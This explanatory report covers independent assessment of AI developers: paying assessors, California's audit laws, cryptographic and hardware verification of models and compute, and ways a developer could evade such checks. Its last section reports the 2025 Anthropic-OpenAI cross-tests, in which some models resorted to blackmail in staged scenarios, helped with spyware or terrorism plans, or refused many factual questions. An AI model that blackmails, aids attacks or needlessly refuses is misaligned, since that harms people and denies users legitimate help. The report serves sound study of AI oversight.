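In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied two questions that can't be answered from a single scandal: how often conflicts of interest distort audits, and whether choosing and paying auditors differently would help. They ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat.

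Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant in the study hired and paid a private firm to do its audit. Auditors had to meet technical standards and renew their certificates every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

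The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly placed about half of them under a new system:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
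4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported readings as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, so they looked compliant without standing out. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent.

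The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. They reported more truthfully about plants that had not chosen or paid them, so the improvement did not come simply from using more honest firms. Certificates, rotation and the threat of losing a certificate had not been enough to ensure truthful reporting when plants chose and paid their auditors.

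Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They argue that the changes work best together. Better pay alone would not stop a plant from bribing its auditor. Backchecks would be less effective if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to be rehired, and random assignment would fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring.

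### What carries over to AI

If an audit costs less than the work it claims to include, the auditor has probably skipped some of it. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even their most limited audit would cost at least $300,000, so a rival should be suspicious if Example AI announces a thorough audit that cost $50,000.

Random assignment is harder to copy in AI because there are so few assessors. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms were active in the first year, and more of them wanted to join the new system than it could use. The organisations able to assess a frontier developer are mostly small nonprofits with different specialities. A random draw could send experts in biological weapons to examine a company's monitoring software, or assign a team that had worked for a rival weeks earlier. An outside body could instead choose the assessor for its expertise. The company would still have no say,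 which may be a more important part of the Gujarat reform than the randomness.

METR, one of the best-known assessors, has fewer than 50 full-time employees, according to CNBC. It has six people at Anthropic. Sending teams of that size to five developers would take 30 people, or more than 60 per cent of its staff.

Money is becoming less of a constraint for METR. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. The two figures are not directly comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. Investors are also funding the field. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds tests of how models perform in particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million. But assessment organizations can't quickly turn new money into experienced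 staff, and the developers want to hire many of the same people.

Backchecks are harder to interpret for AI assessments than for pollution measurements. If two teams measure the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same equipment, a large difference suggests that one of them is wrong. But two AI assessors can disagree without either being careless or dishonest, because a result such as GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depends heavily on how they score cheating.

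Backchecks would suit narrow claims best. A second team could repeat 300 hacking requests on the same version of a model and compare the number of refusals. The team could not use this method to check a judgement that the risk of catastrophe is "very low". If assessors earned a bonus for matching the second team's results, they might also choose questions with repeatable answers over difficult ones.

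The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator that could act on the reports and even order a plant's electricity cut off. Better reports about AI developers may change less if nobody who reads them can impose a penalty.

### Who could choose and pay the assessors

The table compares six designs. Some of them could work together. A pooled fund could hire only accredited assessors, for instance.

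| Design | Who chooses the assessor? | Who pays? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic funding | The company and the assessor, by agreement | Donors | Donors may stop giving, and the company can refuse entry |
| Pooled fund or levy | The fund | Developers, through the fund | Developers may gain control of the fund |
| Government appointment | A public body | Taxpayers or developers | The public body may lack expertise or face political pressure |
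| Accreditation | Usually the company, from an approved list | Usually the company | Approved assessors can still compete to please clients |
| Insurance | The insurer, or the company with the insurer's approval | The company, directly or through its premium | The insurer cares mainly about losses that it would have to cover |
| Licensed verification | Usually the company, from the licence holders | Usually the company | Verifiers may be lenient unless someone checks their work |

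Philanthropic funding lets METR turn down money from the companies it assesses, and this kind of funding requires no new law. Koivula and Tlaie call it unpredictable and too small to support a large field. Donors can also have conflicts of interest if they own shares in a developer or have campaigned against one, so an assessor should disclose its donors.

Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund that would select and pay the assessors. Each large developer might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In 2025 they estimated this contribution at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. Even $10 million would pay for several audits at AAL-2, the moderate assurance level. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, and assessors would rotate between companies after a set period.

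A pooled fund makes each company's money less important to the assessor. If six companies contribute equally and one leaves after a harsh report, the fund loses a sixth of its income, whereas an assessor that worked only for that company would lose all of its income. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could start the fund, but its members might prefer assessors who cause little trouble. A compulsory levy would stop companies from leaving the fund, but it would require a law.

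A government can appoint assessors from its own staff, as Britain does with AISI, or assign private ones, which is closer to the Gujarat experiment. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors, both for-profit and nonprofit, partly because they don't want to rely entirely on governments to have enough expertise and keep up with the technology. They also want auditors to be free of political influence, which may be difficult if they are appointed by a government that wants its own companies to win the AI race.

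Accreditation instead addresses who is competent to do the work. The White House Accord of September 2026 asks companies to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter requirements, but anyone can check her claim against the accord's text.

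Someone also has to supervise the accredited assessors. After the Enron scandal, the United States created a private nonprofit body to oversee the auditors of public companies. It decides who may audit, investigates auditors and can fine them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with standards that the government approves. Many of them work for organisations that carry out or promote AI assessments, so they too have a stake in how the market develops.

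Insurers have a financial reason to find out how safe a company really is, because they pay if it turns out to be less safe than it claimed. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. That association was the beginning of TÜV, a group of organisations that now inspects cars and medical devices, among other things. An AI insurer could offer a lower premium to a developer that passes an outside assessment.

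This works less well for the largest risks. A boiler explosion damages one site, but a failure of a widely used AI model could cause losses in many countries at once, and insurers may refuse to cover them. Policies also limit payouts. An insurer that would pay at most $500 million loses the same amount whether the damage is $1 billion or $100 billion, so it has little reason to pay to investigate the worse case. Koivula and Tlaie therefore want liability laws that clearly assign responsibility for harm, which would give developers a reason to invest in rigorous assessments.

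### From regulatory markets to California's laws

Licensed verification grew out of an idea called regulatory markets. Gillian Hadfield, a co-author of the 2019 paper on cooperation between developers, set it out for AI with Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. They thought that governments would struggle to write detailed technical rules fast enough, but that private companies should not decide for themselves what level of risk is acceptable. A regulatory market divides the work:

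1. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a limit on how much a model may help a novice to make a biological weapon.
2. It licenses private bodies that can show they are able to check for that outcome.
3. Each developer has to hire a licensed body but can choose which one.
4. The licensed body designs the tests and can change them as the technology changes.
5. The government checks the licensed bodies' work and withdraws the licences of those that do it badly.

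The policy nonprofit Fathom published a similar plan in June 2025 and called the private bodies independent verification organisations, or IVOs. Fathom also sponsored SB 813, a California bill by state senator Jerry McNerney.

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the bill originally let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, a court would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the evidence showed otherwise. The presumption would have given developers a strong reason to seek a certificate, but it would also have made a certificate from a lenient body more valuable to a careless company. Legislators later dropped the presumption.

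By July 2026 the bill proposed a state commission to write two sets of standards, one for compliance with the law and a stricter one for IVOs to apply. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) records the California Chamber of Commerce's objection that seven commissioners could not have the expertise to set standards for every industry. Legislators removed the commission too. According to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), the final bill passed the Assembly by 67 votes to 6 and the Senate by 39 to 0, and the governor signed it on 9 September 2026. He signed AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors, the same day.

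The table compares the final texts in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| What must the state create? | Criteria and an application process for IVOs | A public registry of AI auditors |
| By when? | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |
| Must a developer hire one? | No | No, but from 2029 only registered auditors may check the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law |
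| May the assessed company pay? | Yes, at market rates, if the payment doesn't depend on the result | Yes, if the payment is reasonable |
| What about other conflicts? | The state must consider whether an IVO manages its conflicts and is free of the company's control | Auditors may not review their own work or have interests likely to impair their objectivity |
| What about staff who change sides? | No specific rule | Nobody may seek a job with the company during the audit, or audit work they had a material part in there during the past 12 months |
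| What happens to a bad auditor? | It can lose its status as an IVO | The state can remove it from the registry and refer it to the attorney general |

SB 813 is closer to accreditation than to a regulatory market. It requires the state to set criteria for verifiers but not to decide how safe an AI model must be, and developers don't have to hire a verifier. If someone sues over harm from a model, a court may consider an audit that followed the state's standards, but the audit doesn't settle the case.

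AB 1405 has more detailed rules on conflicts of interest. It would stop a consulting firm from designing Example AI's safeguards and then auditing them. Auditors must also tell the company which matters within the audit's scope they did not assess, and where they lacked evidence or access. Licensed accountants can instead follow their profession's rules on reports and independence.

An earlier version of AB 1405 banned auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bans them only from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and apply to the company days later.

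The registry may also be expensive for such a small field. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) gives a state estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version. The final law lets the state charge fees up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If 20 auditors split $5 million a year equally, each would pay $250,000, which could exclude the small nonprofits that now do much of the work.

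Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed both laws. Neither law forces them to admit an assessor or stops them from choosing one they like, so their support doesn't show that they would accept the reforms tested in Gujarat.

In June 2026 two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a draft federal bill that goes further. It would require each large frontier developer to retain an IVO licensed by a federal centre. The centre would review the results and could suspend or revoke licences, but developers would still hire their own verifiers. In July the two introduced another bill with an IVO provision, the FRONTIER Act.

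### When verifiers compete for clients

Competition can make assessors cheaper and better, but a developer may prefer the one most likely to approve its model. Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, told CNBC that without government oversight, assessors could depend on the big developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". Freedman is an advocate for the FRONTIER Act, which Fathom helped draft, but there is evidence of a similar problem in credit ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

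The threat of losing a licence should discourage leniency, but its strength depends on how many clients a verifier has. Suppose a verifier has *n* clients, each worth the same profit, and one of them deserves a bad report. If the verifier writes an honest report, it loses that client and keeps *n* − 1. If it writes a lenient one, it keeps all *n* unless the regulator catches it, which happens with probability *q*. It then loses its licence and every client. Honesty pays at least as well when:

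*n* − 1 ≥ (1 − *q*) × *n*, which means *n* ≥ 1/*q*

A verifier may lose a client by reporting honestly, but if the regulator catches it being lenient, it can lose its licence and with it every client. If the regulator catches one lenient report in five, the verifier needs at least five clients before honesty pays. If it has only two, the regulator must catch half of the lenient reports. A verifier with a single client has nothing more to lose by being lenient, since an honest report would also lose it all its business. Frontier AI has only a few developers, so verifiers would have few potential clients. The calculation ignores bribes, professional pride and the value of a good reputation, but it shows why the power to revoke a licence may be too weak by itself.

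If a regulator or fund assigns the clients, a verifier no longer loses business by writing a critical report. It then earns at least as much by reporting honestly, however many clients it has and even if the regulator rarely catches dishonest verifiers. Where companies keep the right to choose, Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contract terms to stop them from shopping for a favourable auditor. It would also help to make companies disclose which verifiers they had approached or dismissed in the past three years. If Example AI dismissed a verifier a week before a critical report was due, its rivals would at least learn of the dismissal and could ask about the reason.

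Competition could reward strict verifiers if readers of their reports could tell them from lenient ones. In Gujarat, the regulator trusted the old audits of industrial plants so little that it barely reviewed them, so the plants had no reason to pay for accuracy. A developer that wants to convince its rivals gains nothing from a report they won't believe. Example AI could ask its rivals which assessors they would trust before it hires one.

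## Proving a claim without revealing secrets

Some rivals and governments will not accept any assessor that a developer would allow to inspect its model. For instance, a Chinese regulator might trust only its own engineers, and an American developer would refuse to show them its model's weights. Assessors also don't want the developer to see their test questions.

Cryptography and secure hardware can help by letting a computer work on both sides' secrets and release only the result. They work best for narrow claims about files and machines, such as "the model we sell is the one the assessor tested". It is harder to prove how much computing a company has done, and harder still to prove that it has done none in secret.

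### Hashes, signatures, protected chips and zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic hash, the short code that can reveal an edit to a published policy, works for models too. Changing a single weight would almost certainly change the hash, and nobody can feasibly recover the model file from the hash. A developer that publishes a model's hash therefore can't later pass off a different model as the original. A hash alone may not hide a short secret. If Example AI publishes the hash of a setting that is either "on" or "off", a rival can hash both words and see which one matches. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to the setting before hashing it.

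A digital signature shows who issued a message. The signer keeps a secret number, called a private key, and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. But the message may still be false, since Example AI could sign an invented test score.

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that keeps data secret, even from whoever runs the computer, and can attest which program handled the data. In the attestation process that *EnclaveX* (2026) describes, the main processor signs a report containing measurements of the software it loaded at startup. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large models, can sign a report stating that it is a genuine Nvidia product in protected mode. The GPU's report includes a fresh random number from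 the verifier, so nobody can reuse an old report.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Anna wants to prove to a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical pens have different colours. The friend hides the pens, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Anna then says whether they were swapped. If the pens were the same colour, she could only guess, and she would guess right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. Twenty correct answers therefore convince the friend, who still doesn't know what colour either pen is.

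With a similar proof, a developer could show that a model with a certain hash gave a certain answer, without revealing the weights or relying on a special chip. However, *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach as orders of magnitude slower and uses a trusted execution environment instead.

### Proving that customers get the model the assessor tested

Customers can't confirm that a provider is running the expected version of a model by questioning the model. According to *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), attacks by testers can expose safety problems but can't confirm the version. In a related case, a configuration problem kept Britain's AI Security Institute from verifying GPT-5.5's final safeguards.

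Example AI could prove the match in six steps:

1. The company calculates a hash that covers the weights, the code that runs them, the model's standing instructions and its safety filter. It publishes the hash in a public log that nobody can edit unnoticed.
2. The company and the assessor agree on a program to run the tests. A trusted execution environment loads the program and attests to its hash, so both sides can check it before they send any secrets.
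3. The company sends the model in encrypted form, and the assessor does the same with the tests. Only the environment can decrypt them.
4. The environment hashes the files, runs the tests, and signs a report with the model's hash, the tests' hash and the score. The report goes into the log.
5. Each machine that serves customers has its own trusted execution environment, which hashes the model's files before loading them and stops if the hash is wrong.
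6. When a customer connects, the machine attests to the hash. The customer's software compares it with the log before it sends a question.

If an engineer later installs a cheaper safety filter, the hash changes. The serving machines will either not start or attest to a hash that no test report covers. The assessor never sees the company's weights or shows the company the test questions.

This still leaves several questions open.

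| Question | What the hashes show |
|---|---|
| Did this customer's machine load the files that the assessor tested? | Yes, if the hardware is secure |
| Does everyone get the same model? | Only people whose machines attest to it. The company's own staff might use another one |
| Did the company test ten versions and publish the best score? | Only if the log has to include every attempt |
| Is the model safe when someone connects it to a new tool? | No, unless the assessor tested it with that tool and the hash covers the connection |
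| Were the tests any good? | No. An easy test produces an equally valid signature |

### The *Attestable Audits* prototype

Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge built a prototype of the testing step and designed the rest. In their design, each answer a customer receives comes with an attestation linking it to the model, the question and the audit result. A customer who gets a dangerous answer from a model with a good score could take the attested answer to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

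The prototype ran on Amazon's cloud. It tested a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, summarising, and toxic conversations, with 500 prompts for each. The researchers also ran the same model on unprotected machines for comparison.

| | Trusted execution environment | Unprotected, same number of processor cores | Unprotected GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
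| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The protected prototype cost about 48 times as much as a GPU. The protection roughly doubled the cost, and most of the remaining gap arose because the Amazon technology could not use GPUs. Schnabl and colleagues put the prototype's cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but their own prices give that ratio for the unprotected processor.

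Fitting the model into the protected memory also required compressing it. A trusted execution environment can attest that a compressed model came from a particular full-sized one, but it can't show that the two behave alike. The compressed model answered fewer knowledge questions correctly, partly because it was less precise. If Example AI sells the full model, a safety score for the compressed one only approximates the full model's score.

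### Faster hardware since the prototype

Schnabl and colleagues expected the overhead to fall to perhaps fivefold on GPUs with built-in protection. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a much smaller overhead by running the same models with the protection on and off on a single machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips. Protection slowed a 229-billion-parameter model by about 1.5 per cent on four chips and 3 per cent on eight. It slowed training by 10 to 13 per cent because the chips had to encrypt the large amounts of data they exchanged.

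Badly configured software lost 30 to 40 per cent of its speed, so a company that simply switches the protection on may see a much larger slowdown. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, which probably has an interest in low figures, but they report that Nvidia found similar figures. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) also gives an overhead below 7 per cent for a model with 8 billion parameters and close to zero for one with 70 billion.

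Engineers have built other parts of the scheme as well:

- The service described in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) carries out the fifth step of the worked example. Its attested software contains the expected hashes of the model's files, and a loader checks the downloaded weights against them before the model can start.
- Microsoft's cloud business offers a protected service with a public list of the approved versions of the model, its software and its standing instructions, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026).
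- *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes calculating the hash on the GPU itself. This would make it practical to check the weights repeatedly while the model is in use, and not only when it starts.
- Britain's AI Security Institute tried out confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) report in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

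For a model that fits on one machine, cost is therefore no longer a good reason to refuse this kind of proof. That conclusion does not extend to large training runs. A run on 10,000 chips would need 1,250 machines like the one Asad and Grunseid used, and they did not measure traffic between machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concluded that trusted execution environments were better suited to limited checks on single GPUs than to whole frontier training runs. The new measurements extend the range for such checks from one GPU to eight in one machine.

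### Checking a limit on training compute

Suppose Example AI promises to spend no more than 2 × 10^25 operations on training any one model. It then declares a training run on 10,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second. It used 40 per cent of their capacity for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds. The total is:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^25 operations

A rival wants evidence that this figure is true. Inspectors can start by counting the chips and checking their serial numbers. At full capacity, 10,000 chips could perform about 2.6 × 10^25 operations in 30 days, which is over the limit, so the count alone can't show that the company stayed under it. If the company had only 7,000 chips, they could perform at most 1.8 × 10^25 operations in that time, and the inspectors could confirm that the company stayed under the limit without looking at any code.

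Otherwise, the company needs a detailed log. The company divides the run into, say, 1,000 segments and records the weights at the start and end of each, along with the data, the settings, and any random numbers used. It publishes a hash of the log before the assessor chooses which segments to check, so it can't change the records for those segments afterwards.

The assessor re-runs the chosen segments and compares the resulting weights with the recorded ones. A dishonest company might invent segments to explain chip time it spent on a secret model. If 50 of the 1,000 segments are false, re-running 60 gives the assessor about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one, based on the sampling formula for finding a model's failures. The re-runs take 6 per cent of the original computing power, or 600 similar chips for 30 days.

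Re-running exposes the weights and data to the computers that do it, so both sides need to trust the building that houses them. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier provide and operate the computers while the developer controls everything that leaves the building. The only information released could then be whether the segments matched. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this "zero-knowledge", but the arrangement relies on guards and locked doors as well as mathematics.

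Chips differ slightly in how they do arithmetic, so the weights may not match exactly and the assessor has to allow some tolerance. A company might also design data or code that appears to reproduce results the company never computed. Baker and colleagues list detecting such fakes as an open research problem.

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a related method for checking that training followed a set technique for protecting personal data. A trusted execution environment on an ordinary processor gives most of the work to fast, unprotected GPUs and recomputes random samples of the results. This can show that the GPUs did the assigned work correctly, but not that they did nothing else.

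### Looking for missing work

Re-running can confirm the work the company declared but can't detect work the company left out. To address this, compute accounting compares the total confirmed work with what the chips could have done. If too little capacity remains for a forbidden training run, the company has kept its promise on those chips.

At Example AI, 60 per cent of the chips' capacity remains after subtracting the declared run. That is about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, more than the run itself used. Much of this capacity may have been wasted, because chips often wait for data. But if the chips ran at 60 per cent of their total capacity, they performed another 5 × 10^24 operations beyond those recorded in the log.

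Power meters could help, because a busy chip generally uses more electricity than an idle one. Baker and colleagues would look for chips that draw more power than the declared work needs, and for work that takes suspiciously long. Any estimate of the total number of operations would be rough. If the meters show only that the chips ran at between 35 and 45 per cent of capacity, the total could be from 0.9 to 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

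An honest company can look suspicious too. Scher and Thiergart point out that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that needs 10^25 operations may involve 1.5 × 10^25. A dishonest company could do the calculations only once, claim that it repeated them, and use the extra operations for something else.

These checks would not detect a training run on chips that the company did not declare. Two thousand hidden chips, used at 40 per cent of capacity for 150 days, would perform the same 10^25 operations as the declared run. The inspectors would find nothing wrong at the main site, and every segment in the log would match. Nvidia was estimated to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100 chips in 2024, so 2,000 would be little more than 0.1 per cent of that year's shipments.

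A verifier would therefore have to track chips from the factory. Scher and Thiergart think this is more promising than searching for secret data centres, because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips. But millions of older chips are already in use, and developers are getting better at training one model across several small sites. A company could also rent computers under another name, so the verifier would need payment records and the cooperation of cloud providers.

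Example AI can prove that a particular run used about 10^25 operations much more easily than it can prove that it carried out no other run. A rival should check which of the two the company has claimed.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues studied how governments could check each other's large AI projects, meaning those that use thousands of chips for months. They divided the problem into four tasks: confirming that declared work happened as described, testing whether it followed the rules, finding undeclared work on known chips, and finding hidden chips. They proposed six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four.

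| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips sign records of what they ran | Existing chips may be too insecure and need replacing |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters estimate how much work the chips did, and trusted computers re-run samples of it | The estimates are imprecise |
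| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations confidentially | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for contradictions | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Governments use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

A cheat will choose the method that the verifier is least likely to detect. If a government has a 90 per cent chance of spotting a false log but only a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre, the cheat will build the data centre, and a better log check would not help. Adding a second, independent layer with a 40 per cent chance of finding the data centre would raise the overall chance of detection to 52 per cent, because the cheat would escape both layers 0.8 × 0.6 = 48 per cent of the time. These illustrative figures show why several mediocre layers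 may be more useful than one excellent check on declared work.

The layers that depend on people also make the technical ones harder to cheat, because someone has to tamper with the chips or build the secret site, and that person could reveal it. OpenAI credited 85 core contributors in its GPT-4 paper, and Google DeepMind credited 712 for Gemini. But a secret project could involve far fewer people, and the number will fall further if AI takes over more of the engineering.

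Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every method of evasion they identified. Their report is a working paper without formal peer review, based on published research and 18 expert interviews. Many of the devices it describes do not exist yet, and they expect a determined cheat could get around the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner.

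### How soon each method could be ready

Scher and Thiergart gave rough ratings of how feasible each mechanism is and how long it would take to develop. They assumed strong political support and a cheating government willing to spend billions of dollars, so checking a company with less to spend on deception might be easier.

| Mechanism | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| A register of who owns AI chips and where they are | High | Under 1 year |
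| Inspectors who count and identify chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Detailed logs of training runs | High | Under 1 year |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Compute accounting | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Re-running parts of the declared work | Medium | 1 to 5 years |
| Secure processors in sealed boxes that monitor the chips beside them | Medium | 2 to 5 years |

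Slow connections between groups of chips could make some of the other checks unnecessary. A data centre might divide its chips into groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Each group could still answer customers' questions, because sending text takes little bandwidth, but the groups couldn't exchange the much larger updates needed to train a model together. Inspectors could verify the cabling without seeing any code. However, the restriction would obstruct legitimate work with images and video, and it might fail if developers learn to train models with less communication between groups.

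The rating of compute accounting as ready in under a year looks optimistic if it depends on re-running, which may take up to five years to be ready. A verifier who needs an answer sooner would have to rely on cruder evidence or more access. Scher and Thiergart describe the same trade-off, in which inspectors who read the code on the chips need no new technology but see the developer's secrets.

### When the owner of the chips is the suspect

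Every attestation depends on a private key inside a chip. Someone who extracts the key can sign a false report that a machine is running the tested model. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's chip-based technologies for protecting data and software. They also note that leading AI chips lack a separate region used only for security, which experts told them would be easier to protect.

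The developer is well placed to attempt such an attack, because it may own the building that holds the machines. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports that chip makers have favoured designs with very low overheads, even when this makes the chips less resistant to physical attacks. This may be acceptable to a customer who trusts the cloud company to guard its computers, but it is a serious weakness if the company being checked controls access to the server room. Example AI could reduce suspicion by renting machines from an independent cloud provider, or by letting inspectors install cameras and seals.

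Manufacturers can fix some flaws with new software. The design in *Attestable Audits* includes the software version in each attestation, so verifiers can reject a machine with a known weakness. Flaws in the chip itself usually require a new chip. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

The verifier must also trust the manufacturer, which could have built in a secret way to forge reports. A Chinese verifier may be unwilling to rely on an American company's signature, and vice versa. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several manufacturers' hardware, so that each party can choose the attestation it trusts. But every extra system receives the model and the tests, and any insecure one could leak them.

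### Claims that no hash can prove

A hash identifies a model without revealing anything about its aims. If Example AI's model has a hidden harmful objective, the company can still hash it, test it in a trusted execution environment and serve the same file to every customer, and all the signatures will be valid.

Compute limits also restrict dangerous development only indirectly, because a company can stay below 2 × 10^25 operations and still produce a dangerous model, especially as better methods let developers achieve more with less computing power. Scher and Thiergart chose training size as an example partly because nobody yet knows how to define dangerous development precisely enough to check it. They also warned that many important properties of AI systems may remain impossible to verify, even if engineers solve every problem with security and authenticity, because the tests for those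 properties are immature.

Secure hardware could make deeper tests acceptable to developers. Seth and Sankarapu's proposed probes build on earlier designs for running such tests inside protected environments. An assessor could probe Example AI's model without being able to copy the weights, although a signed report would not make the probe more reliable.

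## Rival developers checking and matching one another's commitments

A rival developer is in some ways better placed than an outside assessor to check a company's models, because it employs people who build such models and already has its own tests. However, it also has an interest in finding fault. Developers have tried to build trust directly by testing each other's models and warning each other about threats. Some have also promised to take care if their rivals do the same.

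### The tests of summer 2025

In June and July 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety tests on each other's models, and both published their findings on 27 August. They mostly wanted to know what the models were inclined to do, for example, whether they would help a criminal or deceive a supervisor.

| | Anthropic testing OpenAI | OpenAI testing Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| **Models** | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
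| **Access** | The public interface for software developers | The same |
| **Safeguards relaxed** | Some filters outside the model that would have interfered with the tests | The same |
| **Private reasoning** | Anthropic could not use tests that rely on it | OpenAI read and quoted some of it |
| **Main tests** | Long simulated conversations, and staged chances for blackmail and sabotage | Conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, factual questions, and 13 scenarios that tempt a model to scheme |

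Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, found no extreme misalignment in either company's models. Overall, o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users buy drugs, develop spyware or plan terrorist attacks, and a simple direct request was usually enough. In one staged scenario, o3 resorted to blackmail in 9 per cent of samples and o4-mini in 1 per cent. Anthropic had modified the scenario for these two models, so these rates cannot be compared with its results for other models.

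OpenAI (2025) reported that both Claude models and o3 had perfect scores on a test of guarding a secret password. The Claude models were generally easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini, and they refused to answer up to 70 per cent of factual questions when they had no internet access. On one of the factual tests, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers, but also more made-up ones. OpenAI ran each scheming scenario 100 times and found almost no difference between the two companies' models.

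Anthropic and OpenAI each published results that reflected well on the other, which is some reason to believe them. But each company's tests suited its own models better. Anthropic's software gave models access to tools in a text format designed for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with that format in about 6 per cent of transcripts. OpenAI had developed most of its scheming scenarios against its own smaller models, so the scenarios may have missed weaknesses specific to Claude. OpenAI's automatic grader also made mistakes, and after allowing for them, OpenAI judged Claude about level with o3 on one jailbreak test. Both companies warned against treating the results as precise comparisons.

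The exercise was still useful to both developers. OpenAI got outside support for its view that models trained to reason step by step were more robust, and saw how its models behaved in situations it did not usually test, such as when they could expose wrongdoing by their operator. It also concluded that shared testing software would make future exercises easier. Anthropic learned about limitations in its models and found ways to improve its tests.

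A rival would have learned much less about how careful either company was. The tests covered released models, and OpenAI launched GPT-5 before the reports came out. The tests did not examine training, internal use, the security of the weights, or whether either company would delay a dangerous model. A company rushing its next model could have got the same results as one taking its time.

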